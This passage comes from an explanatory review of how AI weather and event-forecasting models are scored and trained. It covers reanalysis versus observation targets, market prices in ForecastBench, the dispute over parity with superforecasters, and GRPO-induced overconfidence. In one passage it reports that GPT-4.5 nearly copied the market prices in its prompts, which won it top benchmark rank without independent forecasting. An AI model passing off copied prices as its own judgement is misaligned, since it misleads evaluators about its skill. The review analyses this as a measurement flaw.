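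ECMWF trained its AI model, AIFS, with ERA5 rain as the target. AIFS predicts more than 50 millimeters in a day only about 30 percent as often as such days occur in IMERG, a satellite-based dataset. The figure for ECMWF's physics model is about the same. Schmitt and colleagues retrained AIFS with IMERG rain as the target and left the architecture and the rest of the atmospheric data unchanged. For the new model, Laxmi, the figure is 68 percent. Laxmi also overpredicts drizzle by a third less than AIFS, and its CRPS for rain one day ahead is 19 percent better.

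But they computed that score against IMERG, which has its own errors and is now the model's training data. So part of the gain could come from learning a different set of errors.

*Prithvi-Precip* (Pfreundschuh, Kummerow and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with two copies of a model, one trained on rain from the NASA reanalysis MERRA-2 and the other on rain from the satellite dataset IMERG. Each copy did best on the dataset it was trained on, even though the test year, 2022, was not in the training data. The reanalysis-trained copy agreed especially well with MERRA-2, so a researcher who scored each copy only against its own training dataset would have preferred it. Against a third source, gauge-corrected radar measurements in the United States, the satellite-trained copy did better on every measure and at every lead time.

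The final model's apparent lead over AIFS also shrank when measured against radar. Prithvi-Precip was ahead for about 40 hours when measured against IMERG, but had a minimal advantage for 18 hours against radar. It was slightly ahead at 6 and 12 hours against rain gauges in Brazil.

From 2000 to 2006, ERA5's temperatures also have a pronounced cold bias in the lower stratosphere, the layer above most of the weather (Simmons, Soci and colleagues, 2020, *Global stratospheric temperature bias and other stratospheric aspects of ERA5 and ERA5.1*). The physics model tends to be too cold at those heights, and the settings for how strongly observations correct it were wrong for those years. During 2006, enough measurements from satellite navigation signals became available to limit the bias. ECMWF later reran those seven years with better settings and released the result as ERA5.1.

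The faulty years would have made up seven of the 41 in the main training data for AIFS-SUBS, an ECMWF model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead and relies partly on the stratosphere. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) replaced the upper levels with ERA5.1 before training, so the model never learned from the faulty temperatures. (Their paper calls the bias warm, but ECMWF's memorandum clearly describes it as cold.) This repair was possible because ECMWF had found the error and could rerun the analysis, which it can't do for errors nobody has noticed.

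Researchers sometimes accept ERA5's faults to get a common standard. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, compared eight AI models that simulate the climate over decades. Their rules called for training the AI components only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, and they graded everything against ERA5. They concede that observations poorly constrain parts of ERA5, including rainfall and certain climate trends. This is reasonably fair among the AI models, because nearly all of them had the same chance to learn ERA5's errors.

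The comparison is less fair to GFDL-CM4, the physics-based model. Most of the AI models had smaller biases than GFDL-CM4, but its simulation ends in 2014, so the comparison covers only years on which the AI models had trained. Despite training on ERA5, most of the AI models were too cold relative to it in the test years from 2015 to 2024, and some clearly underestimated the warming trend.

### Operational analyses, raw observations and stations

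Developers can reduce their dependence on ERA5 by finishing the training on operational analyses, which are more detailed and come from newer physics models. Aurora 1.5 trained on ERA5 from 1981 to 2023 and then on operational analyses from 2018 to 2023. AIFS-SUBS finished on a mixture of ERA5 and five years of operational analyses. The operational records are short and span several versions of ECMWF's model. Schloer and colleagues also note that this training makes the model's skill depend on the source of its starting conditions, so they kept a second version trained on ERA5 alone. An operational analysis is still partly a model's estimate, and the record-heat results suggest that AI models learn its peculiarities too.

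A more radical approach is to train directly on observations. Systems such as GraphDOP and AI-DOP learn to predict future instrument readings, so their training targets contain no reanalysis. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, with useful skill mainly at short lead times. Pfreundschuh and colleagues saw a similar limit when they ran Prithvi-Precip from satellite observations alone. It was accurate six hours ahead, but by twelve hours it was less accurate than the version that started from a reanalysis.

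Evaluators can also grade models trained on a reanalysis against weather stations. Station errors are mostly unrelated to forecast errors, so they add about the same amount to every model's squared error and don't change the ranking. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri graded seven AI models this way, using 458 stations in India, and found that errors in temperature and wind were 15 to 45 percent larger against the stations than against ERA5.

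At least some of that gap comes from the station readings, not from ERA5 making the forecasts look more accurate than they are. A thermometer measures one spot, while a forecast gives a value for a grid cell many kilometers wide. If the errors are roughly normal and unrelated, station errors a little over half the size of the forecast errors would produce a 15 percent gap by themselves, and station errors of about equal size would produce a 45 percent gap.

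Stations can be biased too. Throughout the monsoon, the AI models predicted slightly more rain over India than the gauges recorded. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri think the gauges are the most likely cause, since wind and splashing make them miss some rain and there are too few of them. A model that correctly predicts more rain than such gauges record can score worse than one that predicts too little.

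In principle, an evaluator could combine reanalysis and station measurements as in prediction-powered inference, with the reanalysis serving as the grading model and the stations as the human graders. The evaluator would compare two forecasts everywhere using the reanalysis, then use the stations to estimate and subtract the bias in that comparison. But this needs a random sample of places, and direct measurements are concentrated over land and in developed countries. Reanalyses are probably most accurate there, because they include more observations from those areas. A correction estimated at those stations could be badly wrong over the tropical oceans.

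## Market prices in the scoring of AI forecasters

Elections and wars have no physics model to supply a reference estimate, but many have a market price. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 percent. Other platforms, such as Metaculus, publish a crowd forecast that combines their users' estimates.

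An evaluator can use the market price as a target, scoring a forecast by its distance from the price, or as a baseline, scoring both the forecast and the price against the outcome and taking the difference. A forecaster who knows more than the market is penalized for departing from the price under the first method, but beats the price on average under the second. ForecastBench, a widely used test of AI forecasters, has used both methods.

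### The price as a target

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of the same name, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks, AI systems estimate the probabilities of possible future events. Half of the questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms. The other half, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise, come from datasets. For comparison, about 40 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered some of the first round's questions in July 2024.

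Many market questions take years to resolve. At launch, ForecastBench replaced the missing outcome of an unresolved question with the platform's crowd forecast on the previous day, scored forecasts by their squared distance from it, and switched to the actual outcome once it was known. Karger and colleagues justified this by noting that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as a question nears resolution.

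Suppose the market price is 0.60 and the true probability is 0.70. One forecaster predicts 0.70 and another copies the market price. The table shows their average scores, where lower is better.

| Scoring method | Forecaster at 0.70 | Copier at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the price | 0.01 | 0 |
| Brier score against the outcome | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Brier score minus the price's Brier score | −0.01 | 0 |

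Nobody can outscore the copier when the price is the target. However, ForecastBench kept updating the price, so the better forecaster could still win if the price moved far enough toward its forecast. The two score equally when the price reaches 0.65, the midpoint between their forecasts, which could take a long time on a question with years to run.

Prices also seem to be weakest when a market is new. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten AI models at five points in the life of 150 markets, without showing them the price. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 17 percent better than the price's just after the markets opened and 83 percent worse just before they closed. The late figure is so large partly because the price's own error is small by then. Seven of the ten models beat the price when it was between 0.40 and 0.60, but all ten lost to it when the market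 was nearly certain. These results have no confidence intervals. If the pattern is general, the price is a poor target for the questions furthest from resolution, which are the ones that most need a target.

Scoring against the market price can still reveal large differences between forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the news and combines ten forecasts by AI agents. On 1,750 open markets, its average squared distance from the price was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without. On 64 markets that had closed, its average squared distance from the outcome was also lower with search, at 0.100 against 0.361. The system with search scored slightly better than the price on those 64 markets, although they were too few to rule out luck. Scoring against the price could not have shown this, because the price would automatically get a perfect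 score.

### The price as a baseline

The institute changed its ranking method in 2025. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so a plain Brier score would favor those who happened to get easy ones. ForecastBench now adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. On its tournament leaderboard, which allows tools and shows entrants the market price, the difficulty of a market question is the price's own Brier score. If f is the forecast, m the price on the day forecasts are due and X the outcome, the adjusted score is

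(f − X)² − (m − X)².

This score is negative on average when the forecast is closer than the market price to the true probability. A forecaster who submits the market price m scores zero on every question.

The market scores on this leaderboard now seem to be based only on outcomes. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) re-analyzes the published code and data and reproduces the superforecasters' market score from the 57 of their market questions that have resolved.

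An error in the price can't change the ranking of forecasters who answer the same questions, because the term (m − X)² is the same for all of them. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a paper by the forecasting firm Vaticinus, proves this and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench data. In each round, ranking models by their margin over the price gave the same order as ranking them by plain Brier score. A leaderboard of margins over the market can therefore still give first place to the model that best copies the market price, so it doesn't reliably measure independent insight.

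The subtracted term, the price's score, does not average zero, unlike the correction used in poker. Subtracting it helps when forecasters answer different questions. In the example, it halves the standard deviation of the better forecaster's score on one question, from 0.18 to 0.09. Even so, it would take about 336 such questions for the advantage of 0.01 to reach two standard errors.

When forecasters answer different questions, the adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's margin over the price doesn't depend on how hard the questions are. Dominus found that it does: when the price's Brier score rises by 0.03, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.02, so an average forecaster looks better relative to the price on harder questions. The superforecasters didn't benefit from this effect, since correcting for the difficulty of their questions would improve their score by about 0.0006.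 That correction is small compared with their margin of 0.0173 over the price.

### What a copier would score

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown scores on a scale called the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

(1 − √B) × 100,

where B is the average Brier score. Perfect foresight scores 100, and always answering 50 percent scores 50. They at first called the index strictly proper, but Kučinskas and colleagues soon withdrew that claim. On a single question, the square root turns squared error into absolute error, which rewards a forecast of 0 or 1. Over hundreds of questions, one forecast hardly changes the square root, so the distortion should be small.

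Before converting a market score to the index, ForecastBench adds back the price's average Brier score, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. Someone who submitted the price on the due date would therefore have scored 72.26. But the price in the prompt is ten days older, and its Brier score is about 0.0076 worse. Dominus calculates that copying this older price would score 70.93. Three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than that. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 75.6, and the best AI system, from the startup Cassi AI, scored 76.6.

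A forecaster's index can also change without any change in its record. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their margin over the market price stayed the same. It fell because newly resolved questions had raised the market price's average Brier score by 37 percent. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable.

Some scoring systems reward copying more directly. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a score that subtracts the average of the other forecasters' Brier scores. Suppose two people forecast 0.50 and 0.70, and a third copies their average, 0.60. If the event happens, the first two people's scores average 0.17 and the copier gets 0.16. If it doesn't, they average 0.37 and the copier gets 0.36. The copier beats their average by 0.01 either way without knowing anything about the question.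 ForecastBench avoids this by subtracting the score of the crowd's forecast instead of the average score of its members.

### How much the price helps

ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price in the prompt. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. The median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50 percent, and 68.1 with it. The typical improvement within a run was 15.7 points. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher still.

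Some models came close to copying the market price. Bastani and colleagues report that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. This made it the best language model on market questions in 2025, ahead of several newer ones. Brier scores improved by 0.036 a year among models that were not shown the price, compared with 0.015 on the leaderboard where models could see it. Showing the price had hidden much of the progress in the models' own forecasting.

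Market prices also help better systems. On the 76 market questions in the original human comparison, the AIA Forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.085 to 0.075 when it was given the market price. The price alone scored 0.096. Alur and colleagues warn that scores obtained with market prices may be a poor guide to performance on questions that have no market.

A model's forecast can depend on the market price even when the prompt leaves it out. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model may find human forecasts through a search engine or remember them from its training data. A claim that the model matches the crowd can then be circular.

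### The dispute over parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Tests of equal accuracy gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the comparison relied on statistical extrapolation. It also said the overlapping confidence intervals were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence of parity than showing that any difference is small.

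Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had pointed out in April that superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. Its *Not So Fast* responded to the July announcement by arguing that the AI systems kept improving while the human forecasts stayed the same. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update their forecasts together. The company cited GPT-4.5's copying of market prices and objected that nobody had checked whether the leading systems did the same. It also cited a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system that relied heavily on market data matched the market but did not beat it.

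The objection about teamwork is sound, since the test measured the median of forecasts people made mostly alone. The age of those forecasts is less of a problem than it seems, because the adjustment compares the superforecasters with 2024 prices and the AI systems with the prices of their own time. But this assumes that markets have stayed equally hard to beat. The comparison favors the superforecasters if prices have become more accurate since 2024, and the AI systems if prices have become less accurate.

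By Dominus's calculation, a system that only copied the market price would score 70.93, or 72.26 if it looked up the latest price on the due date. Cassi's system scored 76.6, so even if it used the price, as it may well have, it must also have added something or been lucky.

Of the 527 entries Dominus tested with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price after a correction for the number of tests, and none scored significantly better. Dominus says these entries lost to the price they were shown, but the test used the price from the due date, which was more accurate. The 527 also appear to include some of ForecastBench's own runs that were not shown any price. The result is compatible with the institute's claim, because AI systems can match superforecasters even if neither group demonstrably beats the market.

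Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price. Their adjusted scores were −0.0220 and −0.0173, and each beat the price in a test without the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers these tests fair because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the designated human comparison from the start. But Cassi's system was singled out because it ranked first on largely the same data, so its p-value is probably too low.

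Newer evidence with fresh human forecasts supports near parity between AI systems and the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which was not a significant margin (p = 0.935), after winning by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. They still took the top four individual places. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, treated it as settled by November that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, which should be a better test.

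### Information beyond the price

A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that the price lacks. One test is to mix the forecast with the price and check whether the mixture is more accurate than the price alone. Alur and colleagues chose the weights that gave the lowest Brier score on two sets of questions.

| | ForecastBench market questions | Liquid markets |
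|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 76 | 1,610 |
| Brier score of the AIA Forecaster | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Brier score of the price | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Weight on the AIA Forecaster | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Weight on the price | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Brier score of the mixture | 0.079 | 0.106 |

On the ForecastBench questions, the mixture did slightly worse than the AIA Forecaster alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the market price added nothing to the AIA Forecaster's forecasts. But the score of 0.075 is for the version of the AIA Forecaster that had the price in its prompt, so its forecasts presumably already reflected the price. The AIA Forecaster's weight in the mixture is also very uncertain because there were only 76 questions. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 0.42 to 1.00.

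The question set from liquid markets, where many people trade, is more informative. On that set, the system was less accurate than the market price, but the mixture of the two was more accurate than either. The confidence interval for the system's weight in the mixture, 0.12 to 0.47, excludes zero. This interval may be too narrow, because the 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each sampled at five dates. The test also used past events, so search results could reveal the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65 percent of search results did. On ForecastBench, removing suspicious results barely changed the system's score.

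The Vaticinus paper reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about language models in general. It fits one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price and another that also uses the forecast, then measures how much the second improves the average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Even a useless forecast appears to improve the fit by about 1/(2N) on N questions, so the paper subtracts this amount. Across 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds, the average gain was about 0.001, so adding the forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1 percent. The gain did not increase between 2024 and 2026. The superforecasters took part in only one round, and their gain was about 0.09, or 9 percent.

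Some of that gap probably reflects newer information. The paper seems to use the market price from when ForecastBench created the questions, but the superforecasters had up to ten more days to answer. On 56 questions, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.087, against 0.131 for this older price. Dominus's figures for nearly the same questions are 0.083 for the superforecasters and 0.100 for the price on the due date. Their lead is less than half as large against the newer price, so the market price already reflected part of what they knew by then.

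Most of the language models in the Vaticinus analysis also had little access to news, since ForecastBench mainly tests them with simple prompts. Systems entered by outside teams, often with search and other tools, had a higher average gain of 0.004, but this depended heavily on a single round. Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems itself, hypothesizes that new information comes from research rather than from larger models. The AIA Forecaster's results fit this hypothesis. Without the price, its Brier score on the 76 questions was 0.085 with search, while a language model without search scored 0.116.

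### Questions that nobody can resolve

Some questions, such as what would have happened under a different policy, have no market and no observable outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose grading forecasts on such questions by how well they predict other people's forecasts. In the group version, each group earns more the closer its median estimate is to the median of a separate group, which replaces the outcome as the reference.

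If each group expects the other to look for the right answer, its best strategy is to look for the right answer too, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains. The hope is that this will lead both groups to accurate answers. The method could then be useful for questions about the distant future. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for long-range scenarios and for judging which measures would reduce catastrophic risks.

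Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that resolved, randomly assigning forecasters to different incentives. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that the reciprocal scoring group also took as much time and consulted as many sources as the proper scoring group. But that review argues that the experiment was closer to proxy scoring, because participants may have believed that the people they were predicting were more skilled than themselves. Predicting a group of equals would give them less reason to be truthful.

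However, under squared error, a group's best report is its expectation of the other group's median, which may differ from its own belief. Suppose the common view is that a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening, and one group finds good evidence that the chance is 5 percent. It thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other group will find the same evidence and report 5 percent, and that otherwise the other group will report 2 percent. Its best report is then 3 percent. The less likely the other group is to find the evidence, the closer the best report is to the common view. Two groups that share a mistaken belief can also both get excellent scores, and if the question never resolves, no outcome will reveal the mistake.

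## Training AI forecasters on market prices or on outcomes

A market price can also be a target in training. It contains much less luck than an outcome and is available immediately. A developer who trains on outcomes has to wait for them, or use old questions and hide all later news from the model. But a model trained on prices may learn the market's mistakes. Developers have trained forecasters on prices, on outcomes and on mixtures of the two, but the experiments so far don't compare these targets on equal terms.

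### How group-relative training works

Most of these developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to the same question, between 4 and 32 in the studies below, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

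where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the question is whether a fair die will show a six, and the model answers 0.05, 1/6, 0.40 and 0.90. With the negative Brier score as the reward, a six gives these answers −0.90, −0.69, −0.36 and −0.01. The average is −0.49, so the correct answer of 1/6 has a negative advantage and becomes less likely. On any other roll it has a positive advantage, but 0.05 does better still. The correct answer is therefore never the best in the group on a single roll. It is best only on average over many rolls, where it beats 0.05 by 0.014. (The punishment depends on the other answers. If they had all been below 1/6, a six would have made 1/6 more likely.)

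All the answers in a group are scored against the same roll, so subtracting the group's mean reward removes the luck they share. The remaining luck grows with the distance between the answers, as it does when an evaluator compares two judges. If the answers were scored against the true probability instead of the roll, an answer of 1/6 would always get the highest reward.

### Levy's experiments

In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) first compared the two targets in a task with known probabilities. Levy trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, using three different rewards. The first reward depended on how close the model came to the right answer. The second simulated forecasting by treating the right answer as a probability and replacing it with a weighted coin flip,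 so that an answer of 60 became a target of 100 with 60 percent probability and 0 otherwise. The third depended only on whether the model used the right format.

After 512 problems, the model trained on coin flips gave the right number about 65 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. The model trained on the true values did so about 75 percent of the time, and the one trained on the format reward alone 67.5 percent. Levy concludes that the noise in outcomes is usually "actively harmful". The advantage of true values over coin flips is clear, at four standard deviations, but the evidence of harm is much weaker. Coin flips did only one standard deviation worse than the format reward, and the 67.5 percent appears to come from a single run. Unlike market prices, the true values also had no errors.

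Levy then trained on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, using the current price as the target. For each question, another language model with web access wrote a short summary of the relevant news. If m is the price and a the forecast, the reward was the negative cross-entropy,

m log a + (1 − m) log(1 − a),

with a minimum of −5. For a given price, it is highest when the forecast equals the price. Levy trained each size of model twice and used the last 128 questions for validation, collecting the model's forecasts on them before it had trained on them.

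| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.661 ± 0.023 | −0.415 ± 0.120 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.975 ± 0.035 | −0.305 ± 0.007 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.995 ± 0.148 | −0.406 ± 0.275 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 ± 0.10 | |

On average, all three sizes overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable model. The two 7B runs had a standard deviation of 0.275, which implies that their scores were far apart, at about −0.21 and −0.60. The worse score barely beats Claude's.

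Larger models had no clear advantage after training. Levy thinks the short news summaries limited all of them equally. One summary misreported whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down in time for the question to resolve yes, and the trained model answered 100 percent when the market price was 0.6 percent. With longer summaries, Claude improved considerably more than the trained models. Some of the trained models may also have been close to the best possible score, which a model would get by copying every price exactly. That score is below zero, for example −0.33 if all the prices were 0.10.

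Levy had earlier tried training models on outcomes, using resolved questions from the forecasting platforms Manifold and Metaculus. The models, which could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, consistently ended up answering 50 percent to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Levy blames the noise in the outcomes and concludes that training on market prices works better.

### What the comparison leaves open

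Levy graded the models against market prices, which the market-trained models had trained on and Claude had not, so the table can't show that market-trained models forecast better. If the prices ran five points too high, a model that had learned this error would outscore one that hadn't. The experiment does show that a small model can learn to imitate prices, which could be useful for questions that have no market.

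The failed run on outcomes doesn't show which training target is better either. It also differed from the price runs in its questions, information sources and tool use, so the target may not have caused the failure.

In October 2026 Levy added a note to the thesis about two further problems. Four of the 512 short summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it. Levy calculates that these could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, averaged over all 512 questions. If all four were among the 128 questions used for validation, the effect could reach 0.16. That is still less than the gap of 0.2 to 0.3 between the trained models and Claude, which saw the same summaries. The more serious problem is that Levy used the standard version of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. Levy regrets this and believes it weakens the results on outcomes.

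### Why dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence

The division keeps updates to a similar size from question to question, which stabilizes training. When the target is fixed, like a mathematics answer or a market price, the division changes only how much each question counts. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that the division does more damage when the target is a chance outcome.

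Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.70 and the model answers 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The table shows each answer's Brier reward relative to the mean reward for the three.

| Answer | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average | Average after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.063 | +0.137 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 0.70 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 0.80 | +0.057 | −0.143 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

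Dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.80 the highest average, which the correct answer would otherwise have. The rewards' standard deviation is 0.114 when the event doesn't happen and 0.049 when it does, so the division magnifies the gain from overconfidence more than the penalty for it.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, worked out which probability the model is in effect learning. For a yes-or-no event with true probability p and large groups of answers, it is

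q = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀),

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the rewards when the event does and doesn't happen. If the answers are all close to some value a, this simplifies, for both the Brier and the logarithmic score, to

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × a/(1 − a).

Training pulls the model towards odds equal to the true odds multiplied by the odds it currently gives. When the true probability is 0.70 and the model already answers 0.70, training pulls it towards 0.84. Once it answers 0.84, training pulls it towards 0.93, and so on up to 1. For events with a true probability below one half, the model's answers fall to 0 in the same way.

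Bereket and Leskovec saw this in a simulation with 20 kinds of event. Standard GRPO ended up giving the highest available probability, 0.99, to every kind that was more likely than not and the lowest, 0.01, to the rest. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They also trained a language model on results from real experiments to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without. In both tests, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions was almost the same either way, so checking only accuracy would have missed the problem.

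Forecasts of world events show the same pattern. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on Polymarket outcomes. With standard GRPO, 39.3 percent of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9 percent without the division. However, the model trained without the division sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, and the team had to add penalties for this. For questions with more than two possible answers, Ye and colleagues show that the division can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability from one answer to another.

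This probably explains part of Levy's arithmetic result. When the correct answer was between 25 and 75, the division would have pushed the model trained on coin flips towards 0 or 100, but it would have done little harm to the model trained on true values. The division doesn't explain the run that settled on 50 percent, because it pushes forecasts towards the extremes. That failure more likely came from noise, as Levy thought, or from too little useful information in the Wikipedia articles.

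### A later price as the target

In a simulation, Lee and colleagues found that market prices are a better guide than outcomes when there are few similar events, and a worse one when there are many. They also tried using a price from partway between the forecast and the outcome. In their example, a question asked in December is whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight by June, and a test in February will make success more or less likely. Traders in December have to estimate the chance that the test goes well, and the chance of a successful flight in either case. Traders setting the later price already know the test result.

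Suppose the test goes well half the time, and the flight succeeds with probability 0.80 after a good test and 0.20 after a bad one. The true probability in December is then 0.50. But traders put the chance of a good test at 70 percent, and they overestimate the chance of success by three points whatever the test result, so the December price is 0.65. The later price is 0.83 or 0.23, which averages 0.53 over many similar events. It no longer includes the traders' error about the test, but it includes some luck in how the test turned out. The outcome has no error on average, but luck affects it most.

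If a model learned by averaging over N such events, its expected squared error would be 0.0225 with the December price, 0.0009 + 0.09/N with the later price and 0.25/N with the outcome. The December price gives the lowest error for up to 4 events, the later price for 5 to 177, and the outcome for 178 or more. This example assumes that the market makes the same mistake every time. In the simulation, the later price did best when the market was poor at predicting the intermediate event and the number of similar events was moderate.

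Later prices also allow training on questions that haven't resolved yet. For questions without a market, Lee and colleagues suggest using a later forecast by a language model that has seen more recent news. A forecast made with only the original information would add nothing.

### Can a model trained on prices beat the market?

Lee and colleagues argue that it is hard to train a model to beat the market using only market prices, so developers should also use outcomes. The model's reward is highest when it reproduces the price, which makes the argument intuitive, but a model that learns from many questions doesn't have to reproduce the errors in individual prices.

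Suppose market prices have a random error, typically five points, that differs from question to question, and a shared error of two points. The random error might depend on who happened to trade that day. A model can't predict it from the question and the news, so the best it can do in training is learn the average price for questions of that kind, in which the random errors cancel. The market's expected squared error is 0.0025 + 0.0004 = 0.0029. With enough training questions, the model's could fall to 0.0004, about a seventh as much. Lee and colleagues' simulation includes random errors of this type, and averaging prices over many events removes them there too.

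The model also needs nearly as much information as the traders have. In this example, it beats the market only if the information it lacks would typically move the probability by less than five points. That may be possible in a market with few traders, but it seems unlikely in the busy markets Levy used, where the model had a few paragraphs of news and the traders had far more information.

Training on prices therefore has a ceiling, set by the errors that prices share rather than by the accuracy of a single price. Collecting more prices doesn't raise this ceiling, but using outcomes can, although slowly. By the crossover formula, if an event's true probability is 0.30, it takes about 525 comparable outcomes to get a better guide than a price with a constant error of two percentage points.

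Levy's experiment couldn't have detected a model that had become more accurate than the market, because it graded its model against the market price. A fair test would train one model on prices and another on outcomes, using the same questions and news, then grade both on the outcomes of later questions.

### Results from training on outcomes

Levy suggested that Turtel and colleagues had weaker results because they trained on outcomes. But their best model did beat a larger one, OpenAI's o1, which was a leading model at the time. They trained it on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 automatically generated ones, in chronological order and using each only once. They then took the median of seven forecasts by the trained model. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, this had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for o1 and 0.215 for the model before training. The market price was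 still far more accurate, with a score of 0.151.

Even so, the forecasts seem to have contained information that the price lacked. In a simulation that placed one bet on every question, the model made $52 on bets costing $433. Almost all of the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 percent, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. On other questions, it did no better than chance against the market. The simulation charged one cent per trade, and every model made a profit, including the untrained one, so some of the recorded prices may have been easier to beat than those a real trader would have faced.

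*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a later study by researchers from the same company, Lightning Rod Labs, is the clearest evidence that training on outcomes can work without any prices. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of 5,120 generated questions, using GRPO without the division. On 293 Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247, hardly better than always answering 50 percent, to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Training also reduced the smaller model's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10. The training set was ten times the size of the one Levy used for prices, but still modest.

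Other teams let the model do its own research during training. Ye and colleagues had a model search a news archive and forecast the same event at several dates, and scored every forecast against the eventual outcome. They trained on 1,028 events. Many had more than two possible results, and the Brier score for such an event adds up the squared errors for every possible result. On later events, training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every result the same probability would have scored 0.771. *FutureWorld* (2026) reports that forecasts also improved over eight days of training on the outcomes of live questions.

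*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used about 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and reports that its trained model finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 percent of the cost. On 265 test questions, the trained model's Brier score was 0.254 and Claude's was 0.256 (lower is better). Both did worse than always answering 50 percent, which would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard because the team had kept only those with a market price between 0.10 and 0.90, but the market still scored 0.189 on them. On the 104 most uncertain questions, the trained model's lead grew from 0.002 to 0.007, but both models again scored worse than 0.25.

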